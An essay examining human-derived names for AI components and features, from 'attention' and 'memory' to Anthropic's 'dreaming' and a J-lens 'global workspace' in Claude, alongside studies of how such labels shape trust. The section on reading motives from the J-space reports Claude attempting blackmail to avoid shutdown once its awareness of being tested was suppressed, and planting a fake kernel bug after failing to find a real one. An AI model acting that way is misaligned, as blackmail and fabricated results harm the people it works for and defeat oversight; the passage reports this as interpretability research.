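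Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, seem to choose their words with this difficulty in mind. They report "internal representations of emotion concepts" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models. Anthropic's shorter post about the work, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), goes further and suggests that training a model to act like a human-like character may lead it to develop machinery that "emulates aspects of human psychology, like emotions". That is a plausible reason to look for such machinery, but researchers need to test what a given feature does before they can say it is part of that machinery.

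### A name with a definition anyone can apply

A name is easier to check when it stands for measured behaviour, as "induction head" does in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022). If a text contains "Katya Ivanova" and later "Katya" again, an induction head at the second "Katya" gives a high weight to "Ivanova", the token that followed the first one, and makes the model more likely to predict it. To identify such heads, researchers give the model a sequence of random tokens twice. During the repeat, they measure whether a head gives a high weight to the token that came next the first time, and whether it raises that token's probability. Because the tokens are random, the head can't succeed by relying on which words usually go together.

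"Induction" is also a borrowed word, from the kind of reasoning that infers a rule from examples. But people who disagree about whether a particular head is an induction head can run the test and compare numbers. They may still disagree about where to set the threshold, and a head that passes could do other things on ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues also made the larger claim that these heads account for much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. That claim doesn't follow from the definition, and their evidence for it was stronger in small models than in large ones.

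Researchers can't run a comparable test for "deception" until they decide what the word covers. It could include passages where a character lies, passages where the narrator discusses lying, or only passages that would mislead their reader. Each definition would give a different number of deceptive passages, and so a different recall.

### A "global workspace" in Claude

One ambitious recent label of this kind comes from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness that began with Bernard Baars. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work separately and without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace where the other processes can read it. People can then talk about it and reason with it. This availability is called access consciousness, and theorists dispute how it relates to subjective experience.

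Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude, mainly in Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, asks which words a given activation disposes the model to say. For each layer ℓ, they compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the activation vector at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's vector at the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how a small change in the earlier vector affects the later one. Averaging over a thousand prompts removes effects that depend on one particular context. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that normally turns the last vector into scores for words gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The "J-space" consists of what one can build from a small number of these directions, usually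 no more than 25.

Researchers can name a direction after its average effect on the output, as with the direction for "spider". This avoids one source of error, because nobody has to read examples and think of a word. But the method can name only concepts that fit into one token, and the name "spider" doesn't guarantee that the direction is active whenever the model is dealing with spiders.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested five properties that theorists associate with conscious access. In most of the tests, they swapped one word's direction for another's and left the rest of the activation unchanged.

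| Property | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It can be reported | Claude thinks of a sport, and "soccer" is swapped for "rugby" | Claude names rugby |
| It responds to instructions | Claude has to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence | "Orange" is the top word in several layers |
| It takes part in reasoning | "Spider" is swapped for "ant" in a question about the legs of the animal that spins webs | The answer changes from 8 to 6 |
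| Many processes can use it | "France" is swapped for "China" in questions about capital, language and continent | All the answers change to fit China |
| Routine processing bypasses it | "Spanish" is swapped for "French" while Claude deals with a Spanish passage | Claude says the passage is French, but continues it in Spanish |

The larger tests gave less consistent results. Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer as expected on 70% of 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step. When the researchers tried swaps like the one for France with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 succeeded, rising to 101 at double strength. Swaps failed most often when the original word was only weakly present, and swaps involving numbers also failed often.

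The best evidence that these directions are special comes from splitting a concept's representation in two. The part inside the J-space made up only 6 to 7% of the representation's variance. Swapping this part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5%.

The tests also differ in how much they could have shown. The J-lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output, so it would be surprising if the model couldn't report them. The tests of reasoning and of use by many processes are more informative, because selecting directions this way didn't guarantee a positive result. The evidence on routine processing is good when it is clear beforehand which tasks are routine. But Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that "automatic" could be defined, for a language model, as independent of the J-space. Under that definition,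 automatic tasks would bypass the workspace whatever the experiments found.

The researchers also found structural similarities. The J-space has meaningful contents only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers, and it accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. Feed-forward layers amplify its directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, which fits the idea that many parts of the network read from it. When the researchers removed the 1% of heads that best copy these directions between tokens, the model's rate of reporting an injected concept fell from 54% to 9%. Removing the same number of random heads did not cause a similar drop.

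### Where the comparison with the theory breaks down

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that Claude has the theory's whole architecture. They found no clearly separate specialised processors. The brain's workspace also sends information back through recurrent loops, which a transformer's layers don't have. The model's access to earlier text doesn't fade within seconds, as the contents of human working memory do. The J-space consists of words, while people can also be conscious of pictures and movements.

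Anthropic invited outside commentary, including from Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed the neuronal version of the theory. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), calls the finding "a landmark in consciousness research" but lists further differences. Workspace neurons in the brain should have a distinctive anatomy, while the J-space shares its units with everything else the layer represents. The J-space also seemed to hold about 25 concepts, while most estimates for human working memory are three or four.

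Dehaene and Naccache's main doubt was about ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. In response, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model blends of two country names. In early layers the activation reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about layer 38 on their scale of 100 it switched sharply to one country or the other. They also tested the workspace's capacity with lists of unrelated words, and only about six were present in it at a time. Dehaene and Naccache accept that these results point to a system with limited capacity, but think it is still unclear whether its limits are like those of people.

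The name "workspace" implies different things to different readers. Dehaene and Naccache hold that information is conscious when it enters the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less", so for them a complete match would have large consequences. They still advise caution, partly because Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience. Recurrent processing theory, a rival account, seems to rule out consciousness in a standard transformer from the start. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the result does not show whether Claude has experiences.

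Independent evidence is still limited. According to Anthropic, the commentary by Neel Nanda, who leads a team studying language models at Google DeepMind, includes a replication of some of the findings on a model whose parameters are public. The replication makes it less likely that the J-space is unique to Claude, but it doesn't settle whether "workspace" is the right word for it.

### Reading motives and feelings from the J-space

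Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-lens to look for hidden deception, where the labels come close to naming motives. In one test, Claude read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down. Words such as "leverage" appeared in the J-space, along with "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the story as a test. The researchers then removed the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional". After that, the model stated that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none.

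Removing the directions had the effect that the words suggested, which is much better evidence for a label than a list of strongly activating texts. But the model still did not blackmail anyone in 167 runs, so recognising the test was only one of the reasons for its good behaviour.

Other examples rely only on reading the words. In one session, Claude failed to find a bug in a kernel, the core of an operating system, and decided to plant a false one. "Fake" appeared in the J-space as Claude wrote the word "add", before its text mentioned deception. This result is impressive, but Gurnee and colleagues chose transcripts in which the model did something wrong, so they can't show how often "fake" appears when the model is honestly writing sample data. They give no precision or recall for the word in these case studies.

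Claims about feelings are even harder to support. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-space directions from some layers, Claude's descriptions of its own experience became flatter and more mechanical. So did its description of a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The directions therefore seem to help Claude write about experience in general, and the result gives no special reason to think they carry Claude's own experience.

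In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to copy a sentence without thinking about a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge appeared in the J-space anyway, and so did the word "damn". Across 40 such concepts, "damn" appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% before the model was trained as an assistant. The researchers tentatively interpret this as the model noticing its failure. They say they haven't shown that the failure causes the word to appear, since the instruction alone might cause it.

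They also list "panic" among the model's "emotional reactions". It appeared in the session about the kernel bug, at the comma where Claude started fabricating. But programmers call a fatal operating system crash a "kernel panic", so the word may have come from the session's subject. Running the J-lens on sessions where Claude looks for kernel bugs and finds them would help distinguish the two explanations.

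## Do these names change what people expect?

A borrowed name can describe a component badly without misleading anyone, since its effect depends on the reader. Psychologists and computer scientists have run randomised experiments with members of the public and, less often, with people who use AI products. The evidence about researchers consists of counts of the words they use, arguments about how those words affect them, and a few personal accounts.

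Nearly all the experiments vary the description of a whole system, for example by calling it "AI" or "a computer program". They don't test names like "attention layer" or "forget gate", which most people never come across, so applying their results to component names takes some guesswork.

### Changing the label

The simplest test is to give people the same text with one term changed. *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) compared ten labels for systems that make or support decisions, including "algorithm", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model". In one study, 397 people rated the properties of such a system, and in another, 622 people evaluated systems in particular uses. The label affected both sets of ratings, including how complex the system seemed and how much people trusted it.

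Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, report that people associate "artificial intelligence" with more competence than "decision support systems" or even "machine learning". This is good evidence that a label can change what people say about a system they have only read about. It is weaker evidence about human terms in particular. "Learning" is a human word too, so the difference between "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" can't come only from one label being human and the other technical. "AI" may sound newer and more powerful.

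Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether human language affects trust in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*. They described fictitious AI products in two versions, one with human terms and one without. The four types of human terms presented the system as thinking, acting on its own, communicating, or being biological. Each of 954 participants saw one version and said which product they would trust. Overall, people were no more likely to trust a product when its description used human terms. The combination of the kind of product and the type of human term seemed to matter more than whether the description used human terms at all.

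Bender and Inie both worked on that study, yet in their 2026 article they write that anthropomorphizing language promotes misplaced trust and over-reliance. Their experiment doesn't support this claim, although it is one of the more direct tests available. It doesn't refute the claim either, because choosing between imaginary products is different from relying on a real one, and an average near zero can hide effects in opposite directions.

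A name such as "attention" is quite likely to affect people's trust in opposite directions. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 people which mental states a language model could have, then had them make decisions that they could revise after seeing the model's advice. People who thought the model more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who attributed more feelings and other experiences to it took its advice somewhat less often. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs, so they may not have caused the behaviour. Still, "attention" could suggest both that a system picks out what matters and that it is aware of something. If these two expectations affect trust in opposite ways, a study that measured only trust might find no effect even though the name had changed what people believed.

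People's impressions of AI are also changing for other reasons. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from a nationally representative sample of Americans over 12 months. The metaphors' human-likeness, as scored by language models, rose by 34% over the year. But chatbots also became more capable and more common in that period, so the trend doesn't show what the vocabulary contributed.

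### Can one metaphor change how people reason?

Critics of borrowed names often assume that a single word can affect someone's reasoning without their noticing. The best-known experiment on this was about crime, not AI. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave nearly 500 students a short report about rising crime in an imaginary city. One version described crime as a "beast" and the other as a "virus", with the same statistics in both. In the "beast" group, 71% proposed solutions that emphasised law enforcement, compared with 54% in the "virus" group. Hardly any students mentioned the metaphor when they explained their answer.

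A difference of 17 percentage points from one metaphor would be large, but follow-up studies have had mixed results. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014) reports four follow-up experiments that found no effect of the metaphor. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers added a version of the text with no metaphor, and in two experiments they measured people's opinions both before and after reading. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) reported that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first study, and that the metaphors still affected people's answers when the materials accounted for this shift.

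So metaphors probably can affect reasoning, but not dependably enough to assume they will in a new case. The follow-up also points out that comparing "beast" with "virus" can't tell us which word moved people away from their usual view. An experiment that compared "attention" with "grouping" would have the same problem unless a third group learned about the same layer under a blank label, such as McDermott's G0034.

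### What users expect

Users can compare a name with what a product does, which may change the name's effect. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) had 260 people work with what they thought was an AI assistant. Some had read a description that likened the assistant to someone with low competence, such as a toddler, and others had read one that likened it to someone with high competence, such as an experienced butler. A hidden person wrote the assistant's replies without knowing which description the participant had read.

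People gave better evaluations to the assistant described as less competent, although both assistants performed at a human level. This suggests that flattering descriptions don't cause lasting overtrust. A further study found that descriptions suggesting competence made people more eager to try a system, so an impressive name may attract users and then disappoint them. But users have to notice the shortfall to be disappointed, and they can't see what a "memory" feature has stored in the way they can see that an assistant has booked the wrong hotel.

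The wording of a system's replies can also matter. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn and colleagues (2024) showed 2,165 people answers from a simulated language model, which called itself "I" in some conditions and "the system" in others. People rated the information as more accurate and less risky when the model used "I", but only in one of the contexts the researchers tested. Adding a voice to the text raised accuracy ratings more generally. Since a voice is not a name, some of what critics blame on vocabulary may come from how a product sounds and behaves.

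"Memory" is the internal name that users are most likely to see. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites research in which users misunderstood what a product's different memory layers store and reuse. Lin describes two opposite errors, that a language model remembers everything about you and that it remembers nothing. People who believe it remembers everything may think the model has learned from a chat when the software has only saved a note. People who believe it remembers nothing may type in confidential information without considering that the company could log it.

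Both errors are understandable if one word covers the parameters, the context window and a separate file of notes. Lin finds a related confusion in the American Psychological Association's guidance on generative AI, which warns that the organization running the AI will probably have access to whatever a person enters, but doesn't distinguish between products that log and reuse data differently. These observations don't isolate the effect of the name, though. Users might be just as confused by "saved information", because most products don't show clearly where the information goes.

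Unflattering descriptions can mislead too. Lin includes "stochastic parrots" and "just autocomplete" among the slogans that people turn into general theories of language models. "Stochastic parrots" began as shorthand for a broader critique, and "just autocomplete" describes the training objective fairly well. But someone who takes either as a full account may underestimate what a model can do with search, tools and a way to check its answers.

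### Counting human terms in research papers

In *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, Shardlow and Przybyła (2022) found anthropomorphic terms in 32 of 81 abstracts (about 40%) about language models from that year's conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The share depends on which words count as anthropomorphic, and would probably be much higher if it included the ordinary technical use of "learning" or "attention".

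AnthroScore, a measure that Myra Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues published in 2024, avoids a fixed list of words. It hides the name of the system in a sentence and has a language model estimate which pronouns would fit the gap. The score is

log(P(human pronoun) / P(non-human pronoun))

Suppose the first two words of "The model thinks about the question" are hidden, and the language model gives "he" and "she" a combined probability of 0.4 and "it" a probability of 0.05. The score is then log 8, or about 2.1. For "The model multiplies the two vectors", the probabilities might be 0.02 and 0.4, which gives about −3. A positive score means the rest of the sentence presents the system more like a person than a thing.

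Cheng and colleagues applied this measure to 15 years of research papers. The scores rose steadily and were highest for papers about language models. News headlines scored higher than the papers they reported on. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) searched hundreds of thousands of articles and also found that human terms had become more common in research on language models.

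These measurements show that sentences about AI increasingly describe it in human terms, but they provide little information about the names of components. AnthroScore hides the name before it computes the score, so "The attention layer multiplies the two vectors" would score the same as "The weighted-average layer multiplies the two vectors". A paper full of borrowed names could therefore get a low score. Counting words also can't show what writers or their readers believe. Part of the increase may have happened because systems now produce more human-like output, which gives researchers more reason to discuss reasoning or deception.

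Shardlow and Przybyła connect this language with claims that AI systems are sentient, but the connection can be loose, as their main example shows. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, who worked with Google's language model LaMDA, suggested that it might be sentient. When people asked for his reasons, he said there was no scientific framework for deciding the question and that his opinion rested on his religious beliefs. Neither those beliefs nor his long conversations with the model depended on the names of its parts.

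### Do researchers mislead themselves?

Names that researchers choose can reach the public. Mitchell gives the example of tests called the "RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset" and the "General Language Understanding Evaluation". When programs beat the human scores on such tests, one headline announced that "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". In her view, the tests covered only narrow versions of these abilities, and programs could do well by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions. The headlines are so close to the tests' names that the names probably influenced the wording, although beating a human score would have made news whatever the tests were called.

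It is much less clear whether names mislead the people who work with them. In *The Language Labyrinth*, Rehak (2021) thinks the names are harmless among specialists, who use them as ordinary technical vocabulary, but cause problems when they spread to journalists and politicians, who may not know their technical limits. An official who believes that a program can "interpret" a case might let it decide who receives social benefits. Mitchell thinks the names affect specialists too, but she cites no experiment that shows it.

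In *Dreams of AI alignment*, Turner (2024) lists more than 20 terms that he thinks distort people's reasoning, including "reward", "agent", "optimal", "learning" and "attention mechanism". He accepts that some are useful and that researchers need some to communicate, but he advises people to replace them at least in their private thoughts. He admits that he himself failed to resist the misleading connotations of "optimal", "reward" and "attention mechanism". In the discussion below the post, he estimates that he probably lost about 3,000 hours to such "word games".

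Turner's admission deserves some weight, because a researcher has little to gain from making it. But he can't know how he would have spent those hours if the terms had been different. He also doesn't say how much of the loss he attributes to "attention", and most of his argument concerns "reward" and related words.

He also says that, after noticing the words other people used, he talked with them and found mistakes in their reasoning that matched the words' connotations. This is better evidence of confusion than vocabulary alone, but he already suspected the words, and he decided what counted as a mistake. To know whether the words caused the mistakes, he would have needed to talk with similar people who used plainer words.

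Turner claims more broadly that much of the case for accidents with advanced AI "comes down to a set of subtle word games". One commenter accepts that the terms are suggestive but rejects this conclusion. The commenter thinks that one well-known argument about reward would still hold if "reward" were replaced with "thing that resulted in reinforcement".

The same commenter thinks the terms aren't that bad once someone has worked with them enough to set aside their earlier meanings and think about the actual process. Another commenter cites "expectation", which to him means a weighted average over a probability distribution, not something a mind anticipates. He would rather people challenge arguments than vocabulary. If a word has led someone to a false conclusion, replacing it with its definition should expose the faulty step.

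A third commenter describes doing this by keeping track of both a charitable reading and a stricter one while listening. He finds it so demanding that he can barely do it when tired. If his experience is typical, both sides may be partly right, since experts know the technical meaning but don't always have it in mind.

The history of "memory" supports the idea that an old meaning can fade. The word has meant a kind of computer storage for decades, and nobody expects a laptop to remember things as a person does. The history of "attention" is less reassuring, because many researchers treated the weights as explanations before anyone had tested them. Mitchell could cite this as an example of her point. But attention weights are easy to obtain and display, and the maps often look sensible. Researchers might have made the same maps if Bengio had never added the word, so we can't tell how much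 of the mistake came from the name.

A name can also slow experts down without giving them a false belief. Shalizi calls the literature on transformers "irritating and opaque", although he attributes part of this to jealousy, fear and his own limited understanding. He already knew about kernel smoothing, but the name "attention" does not indicate the connection.

### An experiment that could decide between them

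Researchers could test the effect of the name "attention" by giving students the same lesson on the layer's formula with one of three terms for its weights: "attention weights", "averaging weights" or "G0034 weights". The students would then see weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 for three tokens and say which token contributed least to the layer's output. The weights alone don't determine the answer, so anyone who confidently picks the third token has treated the weight as a measure of importance.

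Suppose 60% of the "attention" group and 45% of the "averaging" group make this mistake. An experiment would need about 170 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. That is small compared with the studies of the public.

Testing students alone wouldn't settle the argument, because Turner's critics accept that the terms can mislead beginners. The researchers would also have to test the same people after a year or two of technical work. If the gap between the groups had disappeared by then, that would support the commenters' view that experience detaches the terms from their old meanings, while a gap that remained would support Mitchell and Turner. If the gap disappeared in untimed tests but came back under time pressure, that would fit the account of the commenter who loses track when tired.

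Testing established experts is harder, because they would recognise the attention formula under any name. One solution is to invent a component, call it a "doubt gate" for some experts and a "scaling gate" for others, and ask both groups to predict the effect of removing it. This would show whether the connotations of a new name affect experts' predictions, but not whether those of an old name still do, so both experiments would be needed.

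Critics sometimes suggest suitable comparisons without testing them. In *Are Recent Generative AI Models 'Thinking' Thanks to 'Brain-Inspired' Design Choices?*, Bavaresco (2026) asks whether we would trust a "thinking" model's advice on sensitive matters as readily if its makers called the process "think-token-augmented next-word prediction". Researchers could test this by randomly showing people one of the two descriptions and measuring how often they follow the advice. The "next-word prediction" description would have to be easier to read, though, or people might distrust the system just because they couldn't understand the wording.

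### An agent feature called "dreaming"

A dispute in May 2026 concerned "dreaming", Anthropic's name for a new feature of its Managed Agents. Anthropic announced the feature at a developer conference on 6 May, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents 'dream'* (2026). An agent here is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, for example by searching websites or reading files.

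According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), dreaming is a scheduled process that reviews records of past sessions and the agents' stored memories. It looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, ways of working that several agents have converged on, and shared team preferences. It then reorganises the stored memories for later sessions. Developers can let it make the changes automatically or review them first. The announcement describes changes to the stored memories and doesn't mention any change to the model's parameters.

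*I Am Begging AI Companies to Stop Naming Features After Human Processes*, an article in WIRED, criticizes the name "dreaming" as part of a marketing habit that also includes "reasoning" models, "thinking" time and chatbots with "memories". The writer argues that such language can make people trust the tools too much or suspect that they have a rich inner life. In support, the writer quotes a sentence from a research paper in *AI and Ethics*, but that paper is a philosophical analysis of anthropomorphism, not an experiment on the effects of product names.

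"Memory consolidation" would have been a more accurate name than "dreaming" for Anthropic's feature. "Dreaming" partly fits, because sleep helps people consolidate memories and the feature also works on records of earlier activity between periods of work. But this resembles sleep more than dreams. A dream is an experience, often a strange one, that the dreamer usually forgets, whereas the feature produces written changes that a developer can inspect.

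There is little sign that the name confused the people who wrote about it. SiliconANGLE and WIRED both explained the process correctly, though SiliconANGLE also joked that Anthropic wasn't putting its agents to bed. People who read only the headlines may have got a different idea, but neither article reports what readers thought.

The practical risk is that developers who use the feature might assume the agent has reliably learned a lesson when the process has stored a mistaken one, which every later session could then repeat. Anthropic reports that agents at Harvey, a legal AI company, completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming in Harvey's own tests. That figure may encourage developers to rely on the feature, whatever its name. To separate the name's effect from that of the reported figure, Anthropic could offer the feature to some developers as "dreaming" and to others as "scheduled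 memory review", then compare how many in each group turn on automatic changes without checking them.

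## When is a borrowed name justified?

Experiments can measure how often a name misleads readers, but this isn't enough to decide whether to keep the name, because one that confuses some beginners may still be easy to remember or lead researchers to useful experiments. Writers disagree on what justifies a borrowed name. Some require proof that the component has the ability the name suggests, while others point to long technical use, a shared function or the research that the name inspires.

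### Neutral names until someone shows the ability

McDermott put the burden of proof on anyone who chooses a name like UNDERSTAND, and his position still has supporters. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that even experts use language that implies the understanding or agency in dispute.

Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, ask for special caution only with what they call rich psychological concepts, such as awareness, perception, agency and theory of mind, because psychologists dispute when these apply even to animals. They consider "memory" and "reinforcement" safe because these words have separate histories in computing and psychology, and "learning" safe because it is so broad.

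Theory of mind is the ability to attribute goals, knowledge and beliefs to others. Suppose a chimpanzee and a man both see food go into a box. The man leaves, and someone moves the food to another box. If the chimpanzee expects him to search the first box, it may understand that he has a false belief. But it could be following a rule that people go to the box where they saw the food go in. Psychologists had to design new tasks to tell these explanations apart.

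In 2018, Rabinowitz and colleagues built a "Theory of Mind neural network", which passed a false-belief test after training only on the behaviour of other agents in a simple grid world. Shevlin and Halina say psychologists would describe this network as reading behaviour rather than attributing beliefs. They think this makes the result more important, because it shows that a system can pass the traditional tests without representing anyone's mental states. A reader who took the network's name literally would miss that the tests can be passed this way.

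Shevlin and Halina give two more reasons to be careful with borrowed names. Some have moral implications, so a reader who learns that an agent is "intrinsically motivated" may assume it has desires or even moral responsibility. Familiar words can also make it harder to notice what is new about a machine. In 2019, image networks typically needed far more examples than people to recognise an object and could misidentify slightly altered pictures, yet they outperformed people on many medical images. Shevlin and Halina suggest that a new concept might describe this combination better than "perception" does.

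Treating "memory" as a safe name is probably too optimistic. The word's separate history in computing keeps people who know it from being misled, but chatbot users still confuse the different things called "memory" in a product.

The main objection to neutral names is that they may not identify what they name. *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds* (Floridi and Nobre, 2024) quotes John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", on his experience with a neutral name. In 1952 he and Claude Shannon started collecting papers they hoped would help launch the field. Shannon found "artificial intelligence" too flashy, so they called the collection "Automata Studies". To McCarthy's disappointment, the papers they received were about automata, and very few had anything to do with his goal. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon later tried "complex information processing", but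 anyone could call their own information complex.

McCarthy was naming a research goal, though, and the name for a goal has to attract the right people. An attention layer is a finished design, and other engineers would have understood quite well what to build from the name "weighted-average layer". Blank labels such as G0034 are harder to justify for parts that people discuss every day, because nobody can remember many of them. They work best early on, before other papers depend on a name and before anyone knows enough to choose a better one.

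### Technical use can wear away the old meaning

Physicists use "force" for something they can measure and calculate, and they use "charm" for a property of particles without anyone taking the word in its everyday sense. One argument for keeping "attention" is that it will lose its everyday associations in the same way.

Floridi and Nobre hold a similar view, although they think borrowing has done a lot of damage. AI researchers took words like "learning", "attention" and "hallucination" from the sciences of the mind, and brain researchers took "encoding", "channel" and "information processing" from computing. When brain activity tracks a variable in a mathematical model, some neuroscientists write as if the brain were calculating the model's equations. Floridi and Nobre think that some of the belief in human-like machines comes from this impoverished picture of the mind. They consider the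 similarities between attention in people and attention in AI negligible, and the word close to a homonym, like "bank" for the side of a river and for a business.

But they expect language reform to fail, because nobody can control a language by decree. They hope instead that better knowledge will improve what people understand by the words, as it did with "sunrise", which people still say although they know that the Earth turns. Their other example is "horsepower". To sell steam engines, James Watt measured the work of horses in coal mines and found that a horse could lift about 33,000 pounds by one foot in a minute. Engineers still use the unit, and its name doesn't mislead them about what is inside an engine.

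These examples support the name "attention" less than they seem to. Horses and engines share the property that "horsepower" measures, and anyone can see that an engine contains no horse. "Charm" in physics is so far from its everyday meaning that people don't draw conclusions about particles from the name. "Attention" is close enough to its everyday meaning to seem informative, and most people can't look inside the network to check whether it is.

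The researchers who treated attention weights as explanations had the formula in front of them. This weakens the argument for keeping the word in technical papers because readers can see the formula, but only if the name contributed to the researchers' mistake, which it may not have.

### Replacing "fear conditioning" in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have debated a similar case for years. In a fear-conditioning experiment, a researcher plays a tone to a rat and gives it a mild electric shock. The tone alone then makes the rat freeze and changes its heart rate. In *Coming to terms with fear*, LeDoux (2014) proposes calling this procedure "threat conditioning" and keeping "fear" for the feeling of being afraid. LeDoux, who studied the brain circuits behind these responses for decades, says he and others were mistaken to call those circuits the "fear system".

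Many researchers had a technical definition of "fear". LeDoux asked several who had worked on the subject what they had meant by the word, and all four who replied said they had defined it by observable events and hadn't meant a conscious feeling. One of them, Michael Fanselow, wanted scientific definitions to "replace the layman's informal view". But the everyday meaning remained in use. Hobart Mowrer, an earlier leader of the field, had written that consciously experienced fear causes the rat's behaviour, and even researchers who avoided such claims wrote about "frightened" rats.

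LeDoux mainly argues that the feeling and the response can occur separately. In people, damage to the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, disrupts conditioning but leaves the conscious memory of having been conditioned. Damage to the hippocampus, which supports conscious memory, has the opposite effect. People can also respond physically to threats that appear too briefly to notice, without any feeling they can report.

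The name seems to have affected what scientists expected. Researchers found that a woman with damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain could still feel fear. The result surprised them, and leading journals covered it with dramatic headlines. LeDoux says it surprised only people who believed that the amygdala produces the feeling of fear.

*Semantics, Surplus Meaning, and the Science of Fear* describes a smaller correction he had already tried. For years he distinguished "implicit" fear, the unconscious responses, from "explicit" fear, the feeling. Scientists and the public still often said he had shown how the amygdala produces feelings of fear. Adding an adjective to a borrowed name may therefore not be enough. Sofroniew and colleagues write carefully about "emotion concepts" in Claude, but readers could easily remember only "emotion".

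LeDoux considered renaming the procedure "defense conditioning", Ivan Pavlov's original term, but he preferred "threat conditioning" because the procedure turns the tone into a threat for the animal. He argues that researchers can define a threat objectively, as a stimulus that elicits defence responses, even if the word sounds subjective. He thinks clearer terms would also help patients. Drugs developed by measuring animals' behaviour are more likely to change what people do than how afraid they feel, and he attributes the drugs' disappointing results to confusion about what the animal experiments measured.

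According to LeDoux, some colleagues object that conscious experience is too vague for science, and others that the field is doing well and should be left alone. Scientific American's *On the Nature of Fear* shows how little six researchers agreed. LeDoux defines fear as a conscious experience, while Ralph Adolphs defines it as a functional state distinct from conscious experience. Kerry Ressler writes of "fear or threat conditioning", but Kay Tye still calls the procedure "fear conditioning". At least in this group, "threat conditioning" was in use but hadn't replaced the old term.

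### A plain name can hide a real similarity

Fanselow became one of LeDoux's main critics. Fanselow and Pennington (2018), in *A return to the psychiatric dark ages with a two-system framework for fear*, argue that one "central fear generator" in the brain produces the bodily changes, the behaviour and the feeling. They cite a patient, S.M., whose amygdala is damaged on both sides. She showed no fear, and reported feeling hardly any, when researchers exposed her to live snakes and took her through a haunted house. LeDoux cites patients who still felt fear after such damage, but their bodily and behavioural responses survived too, which two separate systems wouldn't explain.

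If Fanselow and Pennington are right, using separate names for the response and the feeling hides their common cause. Researchers might then stop using animal experiments to look for treatments for human fear, because the experiments would no longer appear to be about fear. Fanselow and Pennington admit that the different responses don't always occur together, but think this is because the generator acts on each one separately.

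Both sides could accept "threat conditioning" as a name for the procedure, because the term doesn't imply anything about what the animal feels. They are much less likely to agree on reserving "fear" for the feeling, because that rule fits LeDoux's theory better than Fanselow's. So McDermott's objection also applies to plain names when using them presupposes an answer that researchers are still looking for.

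Jessica Hullman (2026), who criticizes computer science for using language carelessly, proposes "so-called reasoning" and "fake thinking trace" as names for the text that a language model writes before its answer. "So-called reasoning" leaves open whether the text shows how the model reached its answer, but "fake" assumes it doesn't. Hullman herself says it can be unscientific to declare that only humans reason or have beliefs.

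A component's name can also hide a similarity. The name "compression error" correctly describes the arithmetic when similar keys in a fixed-size table interfere with each other, but an engineer who uses it might never compare this interference with the interference between similar memories in people. That comparison could suggest experiments, such as testing whether the order in which a network stores similar items affects which ones it loses.

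### When the part does the same job

The philosopher Carrie Figdor argues that many borrowed psychological words apply literally. Biologists report that neurons prefer, fruit flies and plants decide, and bacteria communicate. In *On the Proper Domain of Psychological Predicates*, Figdor (2017) argues that we should take such reports literally by default. In *Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, a post about her 2018 book *Pieces of Mind*, she accepts that we may learn about minds from the human case but denies that this makes humans the standard. She says we already accept this for the senses. For example, a bat's hearing is very different from ours, but hardly anyone would say that bats hear only metaphorically.

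Figdor's argument is about living things and cells. If it also applies to neural networks, it would justify a borrowed name when a component has the structure that matters in its namesake or does the same job. A single mathematical model that predicted the behavior of both would be one sign of this. For example, one model might predict how long both people and flies take to choose between two options.

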